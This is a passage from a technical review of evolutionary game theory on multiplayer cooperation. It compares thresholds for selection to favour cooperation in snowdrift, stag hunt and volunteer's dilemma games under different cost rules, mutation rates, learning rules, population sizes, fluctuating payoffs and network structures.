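| 5 (stag hunt) | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |

Even in these units, cooperation is harder to start in the stag hunt, where a lone cooperator needs a b/c above 3, compared with 1.74 in the snowdrift game. But hunters resist defectors better. The easiest game for a lone cooperator has a threshold of two, because they bear half the cost that a lone shoveller does and groups still get the benefit while cooperators are fairly rare.

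The advantage of the stag hunt depends on how much cooperators lose in a group that fails. If they split c among themselves, so that a lone hunter loses the full c instead of c/M, the weak-selection condition becomes b/c > H_d for every M and the advantage disappears. Souza and colleagues remark that this change makes no qualitative difference, which is right about the number and stability of the equilibria in a very large population but not about weak selection. The table combines four cost rules with the two extreme benefit rules for groups of five.

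| What each cooperator pays when j cooperate | b/c needed if one cooperator is enough | b/c needed if all five must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 5 |
| c/j | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| c/5 | 1 | 1 |
| c/5, but nothing if the group fails | 1 | 0.2 |

The rule for the cost matters more. Changing it (moving down a column) changes the requirement by a factor of at least five, while changing the rule for the benefit (moving across a row) has no effect except in the last row, where that rule determines who bears the cost.

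These results assume that groups are small compared with the population. When an Amish community builds a church, the whole community takes part and benefits. Souza and colleagues therefore expect free-riders to do better in that case, whatever the benefit, and note that communities often enforce participation.

### Other cost curves

The snowdrift game assumes that each cooperator's cost keeps falling as 1/j, where j is the number of cooperators, so each of a hundred shovellers does a hundredth of the work. In *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person snowdrift game*, Sui, Cong and colleagues (2015) object that taking part has some minimum cost. They keep the lower threshold M, which caps each cooperator's cost at c/M, and add an upper threshold U, beyond which the cost stays at c/U. In their calculations, a higher U raised the stable level of cooperation but barely changed the starting share of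 cooperators needed to reach it.

The sum of the costs again gives the weak-selection condition. Cooperators pay c/M in M cases, then c/j for each j up to U, then c/U in the remaining d − U cases, so

b/c > H_U − H_M + d/U.

If U = d, this is the condition for the model of Souza and colleagues. If U = M, every cooperator pays c/M and the condition is b/c > d/M, the same as the fixed-cost rule. For groups of 20 with M = 4, b/c must exceed 2.51 if costs keep falling up to the twentieth cooperator, 2.60 if they stop falling at the fourteenth, and 5 if they stop at the fourth.

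The minimum cost matters most in large groups. If one cooperator is enough to produce the benefit and the cost per cooperator stops falling once there are five, groups of 100 need a b/c above 21.3, compared with 5.19 without the minimum. With the minimum, the required b/c grows in proportion to group size instead of with its logarithm. The slow growth of H_d therefore depends on the cost per cooperator falling almost to zero as the last few cooperators join a huge group.

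Sui and colleagues also calculated takeover probabilities in a population of 40 with groups of 20. Above the coordination point, the probability that cooperators take over hardly depends on their initial number, because selection pulls the population towards the same stable mixture from all these starting points. They found that raising the lower threshold doesn't steadily improve a lone cooperator's chances unless b/c is very small. Similarly, in the groups of five above, a lone cooperator's requirement is lowest at M = 2.

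Costs could also fall faster than 1/j. Suppose one cooperator is enough and each of j cooperators pays c/j^α. Then b/c must exceed

1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + ... + 1/d^α.

At α = 0 every cooperator bears the full cost c, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and at α = 1 they split it, as in the snowdrift game. Between these values cooperators get in each other's way, so the total cost grows with their number. Above 1 they make each other more productive. At α = 2, for example, two cooperators each bear a quarter of c, so their total cost is half what one would bear alone.

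| α | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 100 | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 1/2 | 3.23 | 5.02 | 18.6 | None |
| 1 | 2.28 | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 | π²/6, about 1.64 |

For any α above 1 the sum has a finite limit, so a large enough b/c makes selection favour cooperation in groups of every size, provided the population is much larger than the group. The ordinary snowdrift game is the boundary case, α = 1. The sum also has a finite limit when costs fall exponentially. If each additional volunteer halves every volunteer's cost, the costs add up to less than 2c, so b/c = 2 is enough for groups of any size.

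*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) studies a game between rational players in which costs fall exponentially. If the cost of volunteering is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to complete the task, whereas Weesie and Franzen had found the opposite for equal cost sharing. The article offers this result as an explanation for some political and military conflicts, where adding players weakens each one's incentive to volunteer but the lower cost makes up for it.

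Defectors can still invade even when the b/c needed for ρC > ρD approaches a finite limit as groups grow. At α = 2, the b/c that cooperators need to resist a lone defector is still H_d, which grows without bound. In groups of 100 with b/c = 2, selection favours cooperation (ρC > ρD), but a lone defector is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over, and a very large population would settle at only about 2 per cent cooperators.

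## Mutation, learning rules, small populations and fluctuating payoffs

The thresholds b/e > d for the stag hunt and b/c > H_d for the snowdrift game apply when mutations are rare, players imitate one another, the population is much larger than the group and payoffs never change. Relaxing any of these conditions can change the thresholds substantially. In groups of ten, frequent mutation raises the stag hunt's threshold from 10 to 512 and the snowdrift game's from 2.93 to 102.

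### Frequent mutation

With frequent mutation, selection favours cooperation if cooperators average more than half of the population in the long run. In Kroumi and Lessard's model, an offspring copies its parent's strategy with probability 1 − u and otherwise adopts one of the two strategies at random, so cooperators would average exactly half without selection.

Mutation pulls the share of cooperators, x, back towards one half at a rate proportional to u. Selection moves x up or down at a rate proportional to w(1 − u)x(1 − x)g(x), where w is the intensity of selection and g(x) the average gain from switching. In the long run the two effects cancel on average, which gives

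average share of cooperators ≈ 1/2 + [w(1 − u)/u] × average of x(1 − x)g(x).

When selection is weak, one can take the average on the right over the mixtures the population would pass through without selection. The time a large population would spend at each x is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(θ−1), where θ = Nu/2 is the scaled mutation rate. If θ is below 1, the population is nearly all cooperators or nearly all defectors most of the time. If θ = 1, all shares of cooperators are equally common, and if θ is above 1, the share stays mostly near one half. The extra factor x(1 − x) makes the total weight on g(x) equal to [x(1 − x)]^θ. As θ approaches zero, this weight becomes the same for every x, as in the rare-mutation condition.

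Write binom(n, k) for the number of ways of choosing k things from n, and Γ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers). Selection then favours cooperation if

sum over k of binom(d − 1, k) Γ(θ + k + 1) Γ(θ + d − k) g_k > 0.

Gokhale and Traulsen had found this condition for groups of three, and Kroumi and Lessard proved it for groups of any size. When θ is near zero, every weight equals (d − 1)! and only the plain sum of the gains matters. When θ is large, the gamma functions contribute almost the same factor to every term, so the weights are roughly proportional to the binomial coefficients and evenly mixed groups count most. The table shows the weights and thresholds for groups of five.

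| θ | Weight on g_0 and on g_4 | Weight on g_1 and on g_3 | Weight on g_2 | Stag hunt: b/e above | Snowdrift game: b/c above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 14% | 23% | 26% | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 34% | 12.6 | 5.01 |
| Very large | 6% | 25% | 38% | 16 | 6.2 |

The last row follows from the binomial weights, which add up to 2^(d−1). The gain that contains b has weight 1 in both games. The stag hunt's condition is therefore b > 2^(d−1)e, and in the snowdrift game the costs add up to

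c × sum over k of binom(d − 1, k)/(k + 1) = c(2^d − 1)/d,

because binom(d − 1, k)/(k + 1) equals binom(d, k + 1)/d. So b/c must exceed (2^d − 1)/d.

Frequent mutation keeps the population close to half cooperators, so the sign of g(1/2) determines whether selection favours cooperation. The stag hunt's threshold, 2^(d−1), is the value of b/e at which the unstable mixture x* is half cooperators, and the snowdrift game's threshold is the value of b/c at which the stable mixture is half cooperators. With frequent mutation, selection therefore favours cooperation in the stag hunt when cooperation has the larger basin of attraction, and in the snowdrift game when most players cooperate at the stable mixture. With rare mutation, neither rule holds in groups larger than two.

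For the stag hunt with frequent mutation, Kroumi and Lessard print a threshold of 2^d, twice the value of 2^(d−1) derived here. With two players, the weights Γ(θ + 1)Γ(θ + 2) and Γ(θ + 2)Γ(θ + 1) are equal, so mutation has no effect and the threshold must stay at 2. The formula 2^(d−1) gives this value, but the printed one gives 4. The general condition from which they took the limit also gives 2^(d−1).

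Mutation can matter even when it is uncommon. If N = 10,000, θ = 1 means that one offspring in 5,000 picks its strategy at random. At θ = 1 the weights simplify, and weak selection favours cooperation if b/e exceeds (d + 1)(d + 2)/6 in the stag hunt, or if b/c exceeds (d + 1)/2 in the snowdrift game. The snowdrift game's threshold then grows in proportion to group size instead of with its logarithm, and in groups of 100 it is 50.5 instead of 5.19. In the earlier stag hunt example, with groups of five, b = 6, e = 1, N = 1,000 and w = 0.0001, selection favours cooperation when mutation is very rare but opposes it when θ = 1. The population cooperates about 50.5 per cent of the time in the first case, and cooperators average about 49.9 per cent in the second.

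Frequent mutation also makes the threshold M matter when each cooperator pays a fixed cost. Because the benefit depends on the weight of g_(M−1), b/e must exceed 2^(d−1)/binom(d − 1, M − 1) for selection to favour cooperation. In groups of five this is 16, 4, 2.67, 4 and 16 for thresholds from one to five, compared with 5 for every threshold when mutation is rare. The required ratio is lowest when M is in the middle, because a player is then most likely to meet exactly M − 1 cooperators, so that its own cooperation meets the threshold.

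The same happens when cooperators share the cost. The next table gives the b/c needed for selection to favour cooperation, again in groups of five, in the model of Souza and colleagues, where a job needs at least M cooperators.

| Threshold M | Very rare mutation | θ = 1 | Very frequent mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (snowdrift game) | 2.28 | 3 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
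| 4 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 5 (stag hunt) | 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The stag hunt is the easiest of these games for cooperators when mutation is rare. When mutation is frequent, the game with a threshold of three is easiest, and selection can then favour cooperation in that game even if each member's benefit is smaller than the cost of the whole job.

### Learning from one's own payoff

People and animals do not always copy their more successful neighbours. Du and colleagues mention experienced ants that forage by their own earlier trails instead of imitating others. In their model of aspiration dynamics, a randomly chosen player compares its own payoff with an aspiration level, a payoff that everyone in the population regards as satisfactory. The player switches strategy with probability

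1 / (1 + exp(−w × (aspiration level − payoff))).

A player switches strategy half the time when its payoff equals the level it aspires to, more often when its payoff is lower, and less often when it is higher. Players don't need to know what others earn. No strategy can take over permanently, because some players switch even when everyone uses the same strategy.

Du and colleagues proved that weak selection then favours cooperation if

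sum over k of binom(d − 1, k) g_k > 0,

which has the same weights as imitation with very frequent mutation. The reason is also similar. If payoffs have no effect, each update is a coin toss, so in the long run every player cooperates with probability one half, independently of the others. The number of cooperating groupmates then follows the binomial distribution. The aspiration level drops out, because raising it makes cooperators and defectors more likely to switch by the same amount. This is true only to first order in w, and under stronger selection the level does matter. The condition does not depend on the particular switching formula either, provided that the probability of switching rises with dissatisfaction and is positive when a player is exactly satisfied.

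Aspiration therefore favours cooperation only if b/e > 2^(d−1) in the stag hunt and b/c > (2^d − 1)/d in the snowdrift game. At b/c = 15, imitation with rare mutation favours shovelling in groups of five and of ten, but aspiration favours it in groups of five and not in groups of ten. In pairs, the two learning rules always favour the same strategy.

In larger groups, imitation and aspiration can favour opposite strategies. Suppose that each cooperator in a group of five pays a fixed cost e. If three cooperators are enough to produce the benefit b and b/e = 4, aspiration favours cooperation, because its threshold is only 2.67, but imitation favours defection. If all five must cooperate and b/e = 10, imitation favours cooperation and aspiration favours defection.

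Du and colleagues concluded that aspiration helps cooperation in coordination games and hinders it in games where cooperators and defectors coexist. Their example of a coordination game is the simplified collective-risk dilemma, in which investors in a failed group end up no worse off than defectors. In groups of ten with a threshold of seven, aspiration favours investing if the multiplication factor F exceeds 0.73, compared with 3 under imitation. A factor below 1 can be enough because a player whose investment decides the outcome gets something back instead of losing everything. With a threshold of four, F must exceed 5.3 under aspiration and 6 under imitation. With a threshold of three, it must exceed 8.1 under aspiration but only 7 under imitation.

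The conclusion does not hold for the strict stag hunt with a fixed cost, although that game is also a coordination game. A hunter whose group fails loses e, and under aspiration dynamics nearly all the weight falls on groups that fail, because only one of the 2^(d−1) possible combinations of groupmates' strategies has everyone cooperating.

### Small populations

When players imitate one another and the population is small, both thresholds rise. With v_j for the benefit to each member and p_j for the cost to each cooperator when j members cooperate, the exact condition for ρC > ρD is

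(N − d)(v_d − v_0) > N(p_1 + ... + p_d) − d p_d.

In both games v_d − v_0 is b. In the stag hunt every p_j is e, so the right-hand side is d(N − 1)e and selection favours cooperation if

b/e > d(N − 1)/(N − d).

In the snowdrift game p_j is c/j. The costs add up to cH_d and the last of them is c/d, so the condition is

b/c > (N·H_d − 1)/(N − d).

| Population size N (groups of five) | Stag hunt: b/e above | Snowdrift game: b/c above |
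|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.37 |
| 20 | 6.33 | 2.98 |
| 50 | 5.44 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 5.21 | 2.39 |
| Very large | 5 | 2.28 |

In a population of 100 the corrections are about 4 and 5 per cent.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton described the cause, which evolutionary theorists call spite, in 1970. Under imitation or natural selection, a player's success depends on its payoff relative to the rest of the population. A cooperator raises the payoffs of its groupmates, who make up a large share of its rivals in a small population. A defector gains an advantage merely by withholding that benefit.

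The pool without a threshold shows how large the effect is. A cooperator pays e and adds Fe/d to the payoff of every group member, itself included. Its d − 1 groupmates come from the N − 1 other individuals, so the average rival gains (d − 1)/(N − 1) as much as the cooperator does. Subtracting this leaves the cooperator with a relative gain of

(Fe/d) × (N − d)/(N − 1) − e,

in agreement with the formula of Pacheco and colleagues. In groups of ten with F = 12, each contribution returns 1.2 times its cost to the contributor, so in a very large population everybody ends up contributing. The relative gain is zero at N = 55, however, and in smaller populations contributors always do worse than the others.

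With a threshold of five cooperators and the same F, Pacheco and colleagues found that the game changes as the population grows. At N = 10, cooperators do worse than defectors whatever their number. At N = 20 they do better only when about half the population cooperates, and at N = 40 the game has a single dividing line, as it does in a very large population. Selection still does not favour cooperation at N = 40. Because the benefits of intermediate groups cancel, the condition for ρC > ρD is F > d(N − 1)/(N − d) whatever the threshold, so selection favours cooperation only above N = 55. If F = 8, cooperators in small populations always do worse than defectors. Above a critical population size, an unstable and a stable mixture appear together, but selection never favours cooperation because F is below d.

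Souza and colleagues kept the population at 50 and increased the group size from 10 to 20 to 40, for a task that needs five cooperators and has b/c = 5. As groups grew, cooperators did better than defectors over a narrower range of population mixtures. With shared costs, the exact condition for ρC > ρD is that b/c exceeds 2.03, 3.82 and 14.9 for the three group sizes, respectively. At b/c = 5, weak selection therefore favours cooperation in groups of 10 and 20 but not in groups of 40. In a very large population, the threshold for groups of 40 would be only 3.0.

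Spite does not arise under aspiration dynamics, because players do not compare themselves with rivals. The outcome depends on how a player's own payoff would change if it alone switched strategy, not on any benefit to others. The condition of Du and colleagues is therefore exact for any population of more than two. If five hunters are the whole population, imitation never favours hunting stag, but aspiration does when b/e exceeds 16.

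### Contributions of any size

*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) analyses a snowdrift game in which each player can contribute any amount. Each player's benefit depends on the group's total, and its cost depends only on its own contribution. A population in which everybody contributes the same amount can be stable only if contributing slightly more gives a player no advantage. In an infinite population, this happens where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. In a finite one, the marginal cost must equal the marginal benefit multiplied by (N − d)/(N − 1), which is the same discount for spite as in the pool.

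The discount can remove cooperation altogether. Suppose that each additional unit costs 1, and that the first unit in an empty pot is worth 1.2 to every member, with later units worth less. In an infinite population, contributions rise from zero until the marginal benefit falls to 1. In groups of ten drawn from fewer than 55 individuals, even the first unit is worth less than 1 after the discount, and contributions fall to zero. With these payoffs, the same happens whenever the group size d exceeds (N + 5)/6, which is about 18 per cent of a population of 55 and 17 per cent of a population of 1,000.

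Molina and Earn (2024) prove in *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability* that many games with a stable positive contribution in an infinite population have none in a finite population, however large, and that the finite population evolves towards contributing nothing. The infinite-population model is wrong when the group exceeds a critical proportion of the population, and that proportion depends on population size. Their result holds for any selection process, and they call the apparent evolution of cooperation in such games an artefact of assuming an infinite population.

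A positive equilibrium may also persist in a finite population without being stable. Molina and Earn (2021) simulated groups of five in a population of 200, with a benefit equal to the square of the total contribution and a cost that also rises faster than the contribution. The residents all contributed about 0.257. A mutant who contributed slightly more or slightly less earned less than the residents while it was rare, so the residents' strategy would be stable by the usual analysis. But in ten million simulations for each mutant, such mutants took over more often than a neutral mutant would. Because the benefit accelerates, a deviation earns more when others deviate in the same way. The mutants' disadvantage therefore turns into an advantage as they spread, much as it does for cooperators in a stag hunt.

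No population size is large enough to rule this out for every game. Molina and Earn found a test for individual games based on curvature, the rate at which the marginal benefit or marginal cost changes. If the curvature of the cost at the equilibrium exceeds 2d − 1 times the curvature of the benefit, then in a large enough population no similar mutant has a better than neutral chance of taking over, whatever the selection process. If it is less than that, some selection processes favour the takeover of such mutants and others oppose it, even in arbitrarily large populations. A game whose equilibrium is stable in an infinite population can fail the test only if its benefits accelerate, because diminishing benefits have negative curvature.

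### Fluctuating benefits and costs

So far b, c and e have been constant, but some storms leave more snow than others, and the road is more valuable on some days. Kroumi and Lessard let payoffs vary at random from one step to the next, with each step independent of the others.

Variation harms the strategy whose payoff varies, because reproduction depends on fitness relative to the population's average. Suppose half the population cooperates, defectors have a fitness of 1, and cooperators have 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Cooperators produce 60 per cent of the offspring in a good step and 33 per cent in a bad one. Their average share is about 47 per cent, although their mean fitness equals that of the defectors. They gain less in a good step than they lose in a bad one, because their success also raises the average they compete against.

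By the same reasoning, variation in defectors' payoffs helps cooperators. If cooperating always costs the same amount and brings the cooperator nothing, constant payoffs would always favour defection. But if only defectors' payoffs fluctuate, and they all fluctuate together, Kroumi and Lessard find that weak selection favours cooperation once the variance exceeds twice the mean cost. This threshold is the same for every group size and mutation rate.

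Here and below, means, variances and covariances are scaled, that is, divided by the intensity of selection w. To first order, fluctuations multiply the cooperators' payoff advantage by 1 minus the population's average payoff. They therefore subtract the mean of the product of these two quantities. In the stag hunt, the cooperators' advantage is bx^(d−1) − e and the average payoff is x times that, so the product is

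x(bx^(d−1) − e)² = b²x^(2d−1) − 2be·x^d + e²x.

With rare mutation all x count equally, and the averages of the three powers of x are 1/(2d), 1/(d + 1) and 1/2. Writing V_b and V_e for the two variances, K for the covariance of benefit and cost, and b and e for the means, selection favours cooperation if

(b − V_b/2)/d − (e + V_e/2) + 2K/(d + 1) > 0.

This is Kroumi and Lessard's condition. Fluctuations have the same effect as lowering the benefit by half its variance and raising the cost by half its variance. Variance in the cost matters more, because hunters bear the cost in every group but receive b only when everyone in the group hunts. In groups of five with b = 6 and e = 1, selection favours defection if V_b exceeds 2 when only the benefit fluctuates, or if V_e exceeds 0.4 when only the cost does.

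For the snowdrift game, let q = (1 − x)^(d−1) be the chance that all of a player's groupmates defect and t = 1 − (1 − x)^d the chance that a random group does the job. The cooperators' advantage is bq − ct/(dx) and the average payoff is t(b − c/d). Their product is

b²qt − bc[qt/d + t²/(dx)] + c²t²/(d²x).

Averaged over all x, qt is 1/(2d) and t²/x is 2H_d − H_2d, where H_2d is the harmonic number for 2d. Call the second quantity L. Multiplying everything by d gives the condition

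b − cH_d − V_b/2 − (L/d)V_c + [L + 1/(2d)]K > 0.

Kroumi and Lessard's printed formula swaps the coefficients of the two variances, giving 1/2 to V_c and L/d to V_b. The coefficients they derive just before it agree with the order given here. In groups of five, L/d is 0.33. If b = 3 and c = 1, selection turns against cooperation when V_b exceeds 1.43 if only b varies, or when V_c exceeds 2.19 if only c varies. The printed formula would swap these two limits.

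These variances imply fluctuations much larger than the mean payoffs. At w = 0.0001, a scaled mean benefit of 3 is an actual benefit of 0.0003, and a scaled variance of 1.43 is a standard deviation of 0.012, forty times as much. Fluctuations about as large as the mean would have a negligible effect. A benefit with such a small mean and wide spread must sometimes be negative, unless it is nearly always close to zero and very rarely large, which the model rules out by neglecting third moments. Yet Kroumi and Lessard describe benefit and cost as positive. Their conditions therefore fit environments where a joint project sometimes causes large losses better than ones where its value varies but stays positive.

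The effects on takeover by a single individual go in the same direction. Kroumi, Martin and Lessard (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation with respect to fixation probabilities in multi-player games*, found that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over, and a lone defector less likely, if defectors' payoffs vary more together or cooperators' payoffs vary less together. They conclude that in social dilemmas with random benefits and costs, cooperation evolves most easily in small groups with small variances and a large covariance. Kroumi, Martin and colleagues, in *Effect of Variability in Payoffs on Conditions for the Evolution of Cooperation*, report the same effect of variability for pairs in a small population.

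A positive covariance helps cooperation in both games, but in large groups it can make selection favour cooperation only in the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, the coefficients of b, V_b and K all approach zero as d grows, which leaves −(e + V_e/2). This is always negative, so selection favours defection in large enough groups even when the covariance is strong.

In a large snowdrift group, someone almost always cooperates, so everyone receives b and a cooperator differs from a defector only in bearing a share of c. If the cost is high when the benefit is high, it matters less, because everyone's payoff is high and the cooperator falls behind by a smaller proportion. The covariance therefore reduces the effective cost from c to c − K. In large enough groups, selection favours cooperation if K exceeds the mean cost, whatever the mutation rate.

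Suppose b averages 3 and c averages 1, and they rise and fall together by the same amount, with V_b, V_c and K all equal to 1.5. This could happen if the storms that make a road hardest to clear also make it most valuable. Selection then favours cooperation in groups of every size, whereas with constant payoffs it does so only in groups of up to ten.

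## Networks and separate communities

The conditions so far assume that any individual can share a group with any other and can copy or replace any other. But animals and people mostly interact with their neighbours. If offspring settle near their parents, or people copy those around them, neighbours tend to use the same strategy, so cooperators receive more of the benefits that cooperators produce. But neighbours are also rivals, and a cooperator gains little advantage by helping them. The balance between these effects depends on the network, the game and the rule by which strategies spread.

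### One coefficient for pairs

Corina Tarnita and colleagues showed in 2009 that for games between two players under weak selection, a single number σ, the structure coefficient, sums up the effect of a population's structure. Selection favours cooperation (ρC > ρD) if

σ × (payoff when both cooperate) + (cooperator's payoff against a defector) > (defector's payoff against a cooperator) + σ × (payoff when both defect).

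If σ = 2, games between players with the same strategy count twice as much as games between a cooperator and a defector. In a large mixed population, σ = 1.

In the stag hunt the condition is σ(b − e) − e > 0, so b/e must exceed (1 + σ)/σ. In the snowdrift game it is σ(b − c/2) + (b − c) > b, so b/c must exceed 1/σ + 1/2.

In death–birth updating, a common model of local competition, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant place, with chances proportional to their fitness. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, this gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), so σ is 2 when everyone has three neighbours.

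| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Very large σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: b/e above | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game: b/c above | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Donation game: benefit/cost above | Never favoured | 3 | 1 |

With three neighbours each, selection favours shovelling whenever a lone shoveller would gain, that is, when b/c is above 1. If σ is larger than 2, as on a ring where everyone has two neighbours, selection can favour shovelling even when a lone shoveller would lose. When σ is very large, cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, so selection favours cooperation if two cooperators each earn more than two defectors do.

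### What the coefficients weigh in groups

Games with d players need up to d − 1 coefficients, as Wu and colleagues proved. They weigh a different list of payoff differences from the gains from switching. In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) define the gain from flipping f_j as the payoff of a cooperator with j cooperating groupmates minus the payoff of a defector with j defecting groupmates. Selection favours cooperation if

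s_0 f_0 + s_1 f_1 + ... + s_(d−1) f_(d−1) > 0,

where the coefficients s_j add up to 1. One can read s_j as the effective probability that a player has j groupmates with its own strategy. In a large mixed population each s_j is 1/d.

In the strict stag hunt every f_j is −e except the last, which is b − e. The condition is therefore b/e > 1/s_(d−1). The volunteer's dilemma, where one cooperator is enough and each cooperator pays e, has exactly the same gains from flipping. The two games therefore have the same threshold in any such population, however its members are connected. In the snowdrift game with shared costs the condition is

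b/c > (s_0 + s_1/2 + s_2/3 + ... + s_(d−1)/d) / s_(d−1).

Equal coefficients give the familiar thresholds d and H_d.

Population structures are easy to rank when each has a single coefficient σ, because a larger σ always helps cooperation. *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games* (Peña, Wu and Traulsen, 2016) extends the ranking to groups. It covers games in which everyone prefers their groupmates to cooperate and full cooperation gives a higher payoff than full defection. In these games f_j never falls as j rises, so moving weight from small j to large j never hurts cooperation. One structure ranks above another in the paper's "containment order" if it favours cooperation in every game where the other does, and in some others too.

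The stag hunt belongs to this class if b > e, and the snowdrift game does if b > c/d. A higher-ranked structure therefore never has a higher threshold in either game. Peña and colleagues proved that rings and populations divided into more than two groups both rank above mixed populations of the same size. In the divided populations, groups occasionally split, and each new group replaces another. As the number of groups grows, s_(d−1) approaches 1, and the thresholds approach b/e = 1 for the stag hunt and b/c = 1/d for the snowdrift game.

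Some structures cannot be ranked against each other. For example, in groups of three or more, imitation and aspiration dynamics in large mixed populations each favour cooperation in some games where the other does not. For such cases, Peña and colleagues propose a "volume order", which compares the share of all cooperation games in which each structure favours cooperation. That share does not show whether a structure favours cooperation in a particular game. The last coefficient is enough to compare any two structures for the strict stag hunt, but comparing them for the snowdrift game requires all the coefficients.

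### Rings and regular networks

The mechanism is easiest to see on a ring, where each individual plays one game with its two neighbours, so d = 3. Under weak selection, the boundary between a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors can move only when an individual beside it dies. If the outermost cooperator dies, the candidates to replace it are a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and a defector with one. If the outermost defector dies, the candidates are a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and a defector with none. Cooperators spread if the payoffs of the two candidate cooperators add up to more than those of the two candidate defectors.

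In the stag hunt, the condition is (b − e) − e > 0, or b/e > 2, compared with b/e > 3 in a large mixed population. In the snowdrift game, it is (b − c/3) + (b − c/2) > b, or b/c > 5/6, compared with b/c > 1.83 in a large mixed population.

For networks where each individual has three or more neighbours, Peña and colleagues use an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours. If each individual has four neighbours and a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability (1 + 2x)/3 and a defector's neighbour with probability 2x/3, so about a third of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate even when cooperators are very rare. In groups of five, the weights s_0 to s_4 are then 5, 16, 26, 31 and 22 per cent, instead of 20 per cent each.

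The next table gives the resulting thresholds for groups of five. The outer columns use the same approximation but weight the stages of a takeover by 1 − x or x, as in a mixed population.

| Game and population | ρC > 1/N | ρC > ρD | ρD < 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, mixed | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt, four neighbours each | 9.05 | 4.46 | 2.96 |
| Snowdrift game, mixed | 1.74 | 2.28 | 5 |
| Snowdrift game, four neighbours each | 1.15 | 1.50 | 2.57 |

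The network helps stag hunters mainly at the start, when a hunter in a mixed population would almost never find four others. Clustering adds little once most individuals hunt. In the snowdrift game, the largest reduction is in the last column. When defectors are rare but clustered, they often end up in groups where nobody shovels.

The benefit to cooperation shrinks as groups grow. The stag hunt's threshold for ρC > ρD falls from 4 to 3.2 in groups of four, but only from 10 to 9.84 in groups of ten.

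The rule that the threshold M does not matter when each cooperator pays a fixed cost also fails on networks. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (Su, Zhou and Wang, 2018) gives the condition for a threshold of two in terms of the coefficients. When this condition is extended to every threshold in groups of five, b/e must exceed 4.46, 2.07, 1.71, 2.07 and 4.46 for M from one to five, compared with 5 for each in a large mixed population. The required b/e falls most for the middle thresholds because a cooperator on a network tends to have more cooperating groupmates than a defector has, so its group reaches a middle threshold much more often.

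### Whose games, and which rivals

In the results above, each individual earns its payoff from one game, played with its own neighbours. Sui and colleagues assume that it also plays in the games its neighbours organise, so an individual with four neighbours plays five games. Each neighbourhood then forms a group, which makes the population a simple hypergraph, a network whose links join groups instead of pairs.

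For the snowdrift game under death–birth updating, they derived two critical values of b/c, both of which rise with the number of neighbours. Above the lower value, a lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over, and above the higher value, a lone defector is also less likely than a neutral mutant to do so. With four neighbours, the critical values are 1.50 and 3.06, compared with 1.74 and 5 in a large mixed population. Their simulations of populations of 100 agreed well with the equations, even on networks where some individuals had far more neighbours than others, though the approximation worsened as the number of neighbours rose.

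In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) also let each individual play in its neighbours' games, and derived equations for games with any number of strategies. Their main update rule is pairwise comparison, the imitation rule Pacheco and colleagues used, applied here between neighbours. Under this rule an individual competes with its neighbours, whereas under death–birth updating it competes with its neighbours' neighbours, who receive fewer of the benefits it produces.

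Wang and colleagues apply their equations to public goods games with punishment. In the ordinary public goods game without a threshold, pairwise comparison gives the same condition on a network as in a mixed population. Their equations give a different result for the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. The table compares the thresholds for ρC > ρD in groups of five.

| Population and rule | Stag hunt: b/e above | Snowdrift game: b/c above |
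|---|---|---|
| Large mixed population | 5 | 2.28 |
| Network, death–birth, one game each | 4.46 | 1.50 |
| Network, death–birth, five games each | 4.46 | 1.89 |
| Network, pairwise comparison, five games each | 5.58 | 2.52 |

Under pairwise comparison, the network makes cooperation harder in both games. If individuals played only their own game, pairwise comparison would never favour cooperation in either. Strategies spread only across links between a cooperator and a defector. In the stag hunt, the cooperator on such a link is in a failed hunt, and in the snowdrift game the defector already has a clear road because the neighbour shovels.

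The approximation also assumes that an individual's neighbours are not neighbours of one another, which is roughly true of large random networks but not of lattices. Peña and colleagues simulated populations of 100 under death–birth updating, with ten million runs for each fixation probability. Their formulas matched the results on random networks but were too favourable to cooperation on lattices and on rings with four or more neighbours each. In the volunteer's dilemma on lattices and rings with six or more neighbours, b/e had to be higher than in a mixed population. The same must be true of the strict stag hunt, because it has the same gains from flipping.

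### Weakly linked communities

In *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, Pires and Broom (2024) study a population divided into communities whose members rarely leave. The whole community plays each game, so d is now the community's size. A mutant's strategy must first take over its own community and then spread to the others one at a time, each time starting from a single individual from outside who replaces a member.

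Inside a community, defectors always do better than cooperators, because everyone receives the same benefit. In the stag hunt, hunters lose e at each of the d − 1 mixed stages of a takeover. Between communities, a hunter from a community of hunters earns b − e, while a defector from a community of defectors earns nothing. With many communities, selection favours cooperation if the advantage between communities exceeds the total loss within them:

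b − e > (d − 1)e, or b/e > d.

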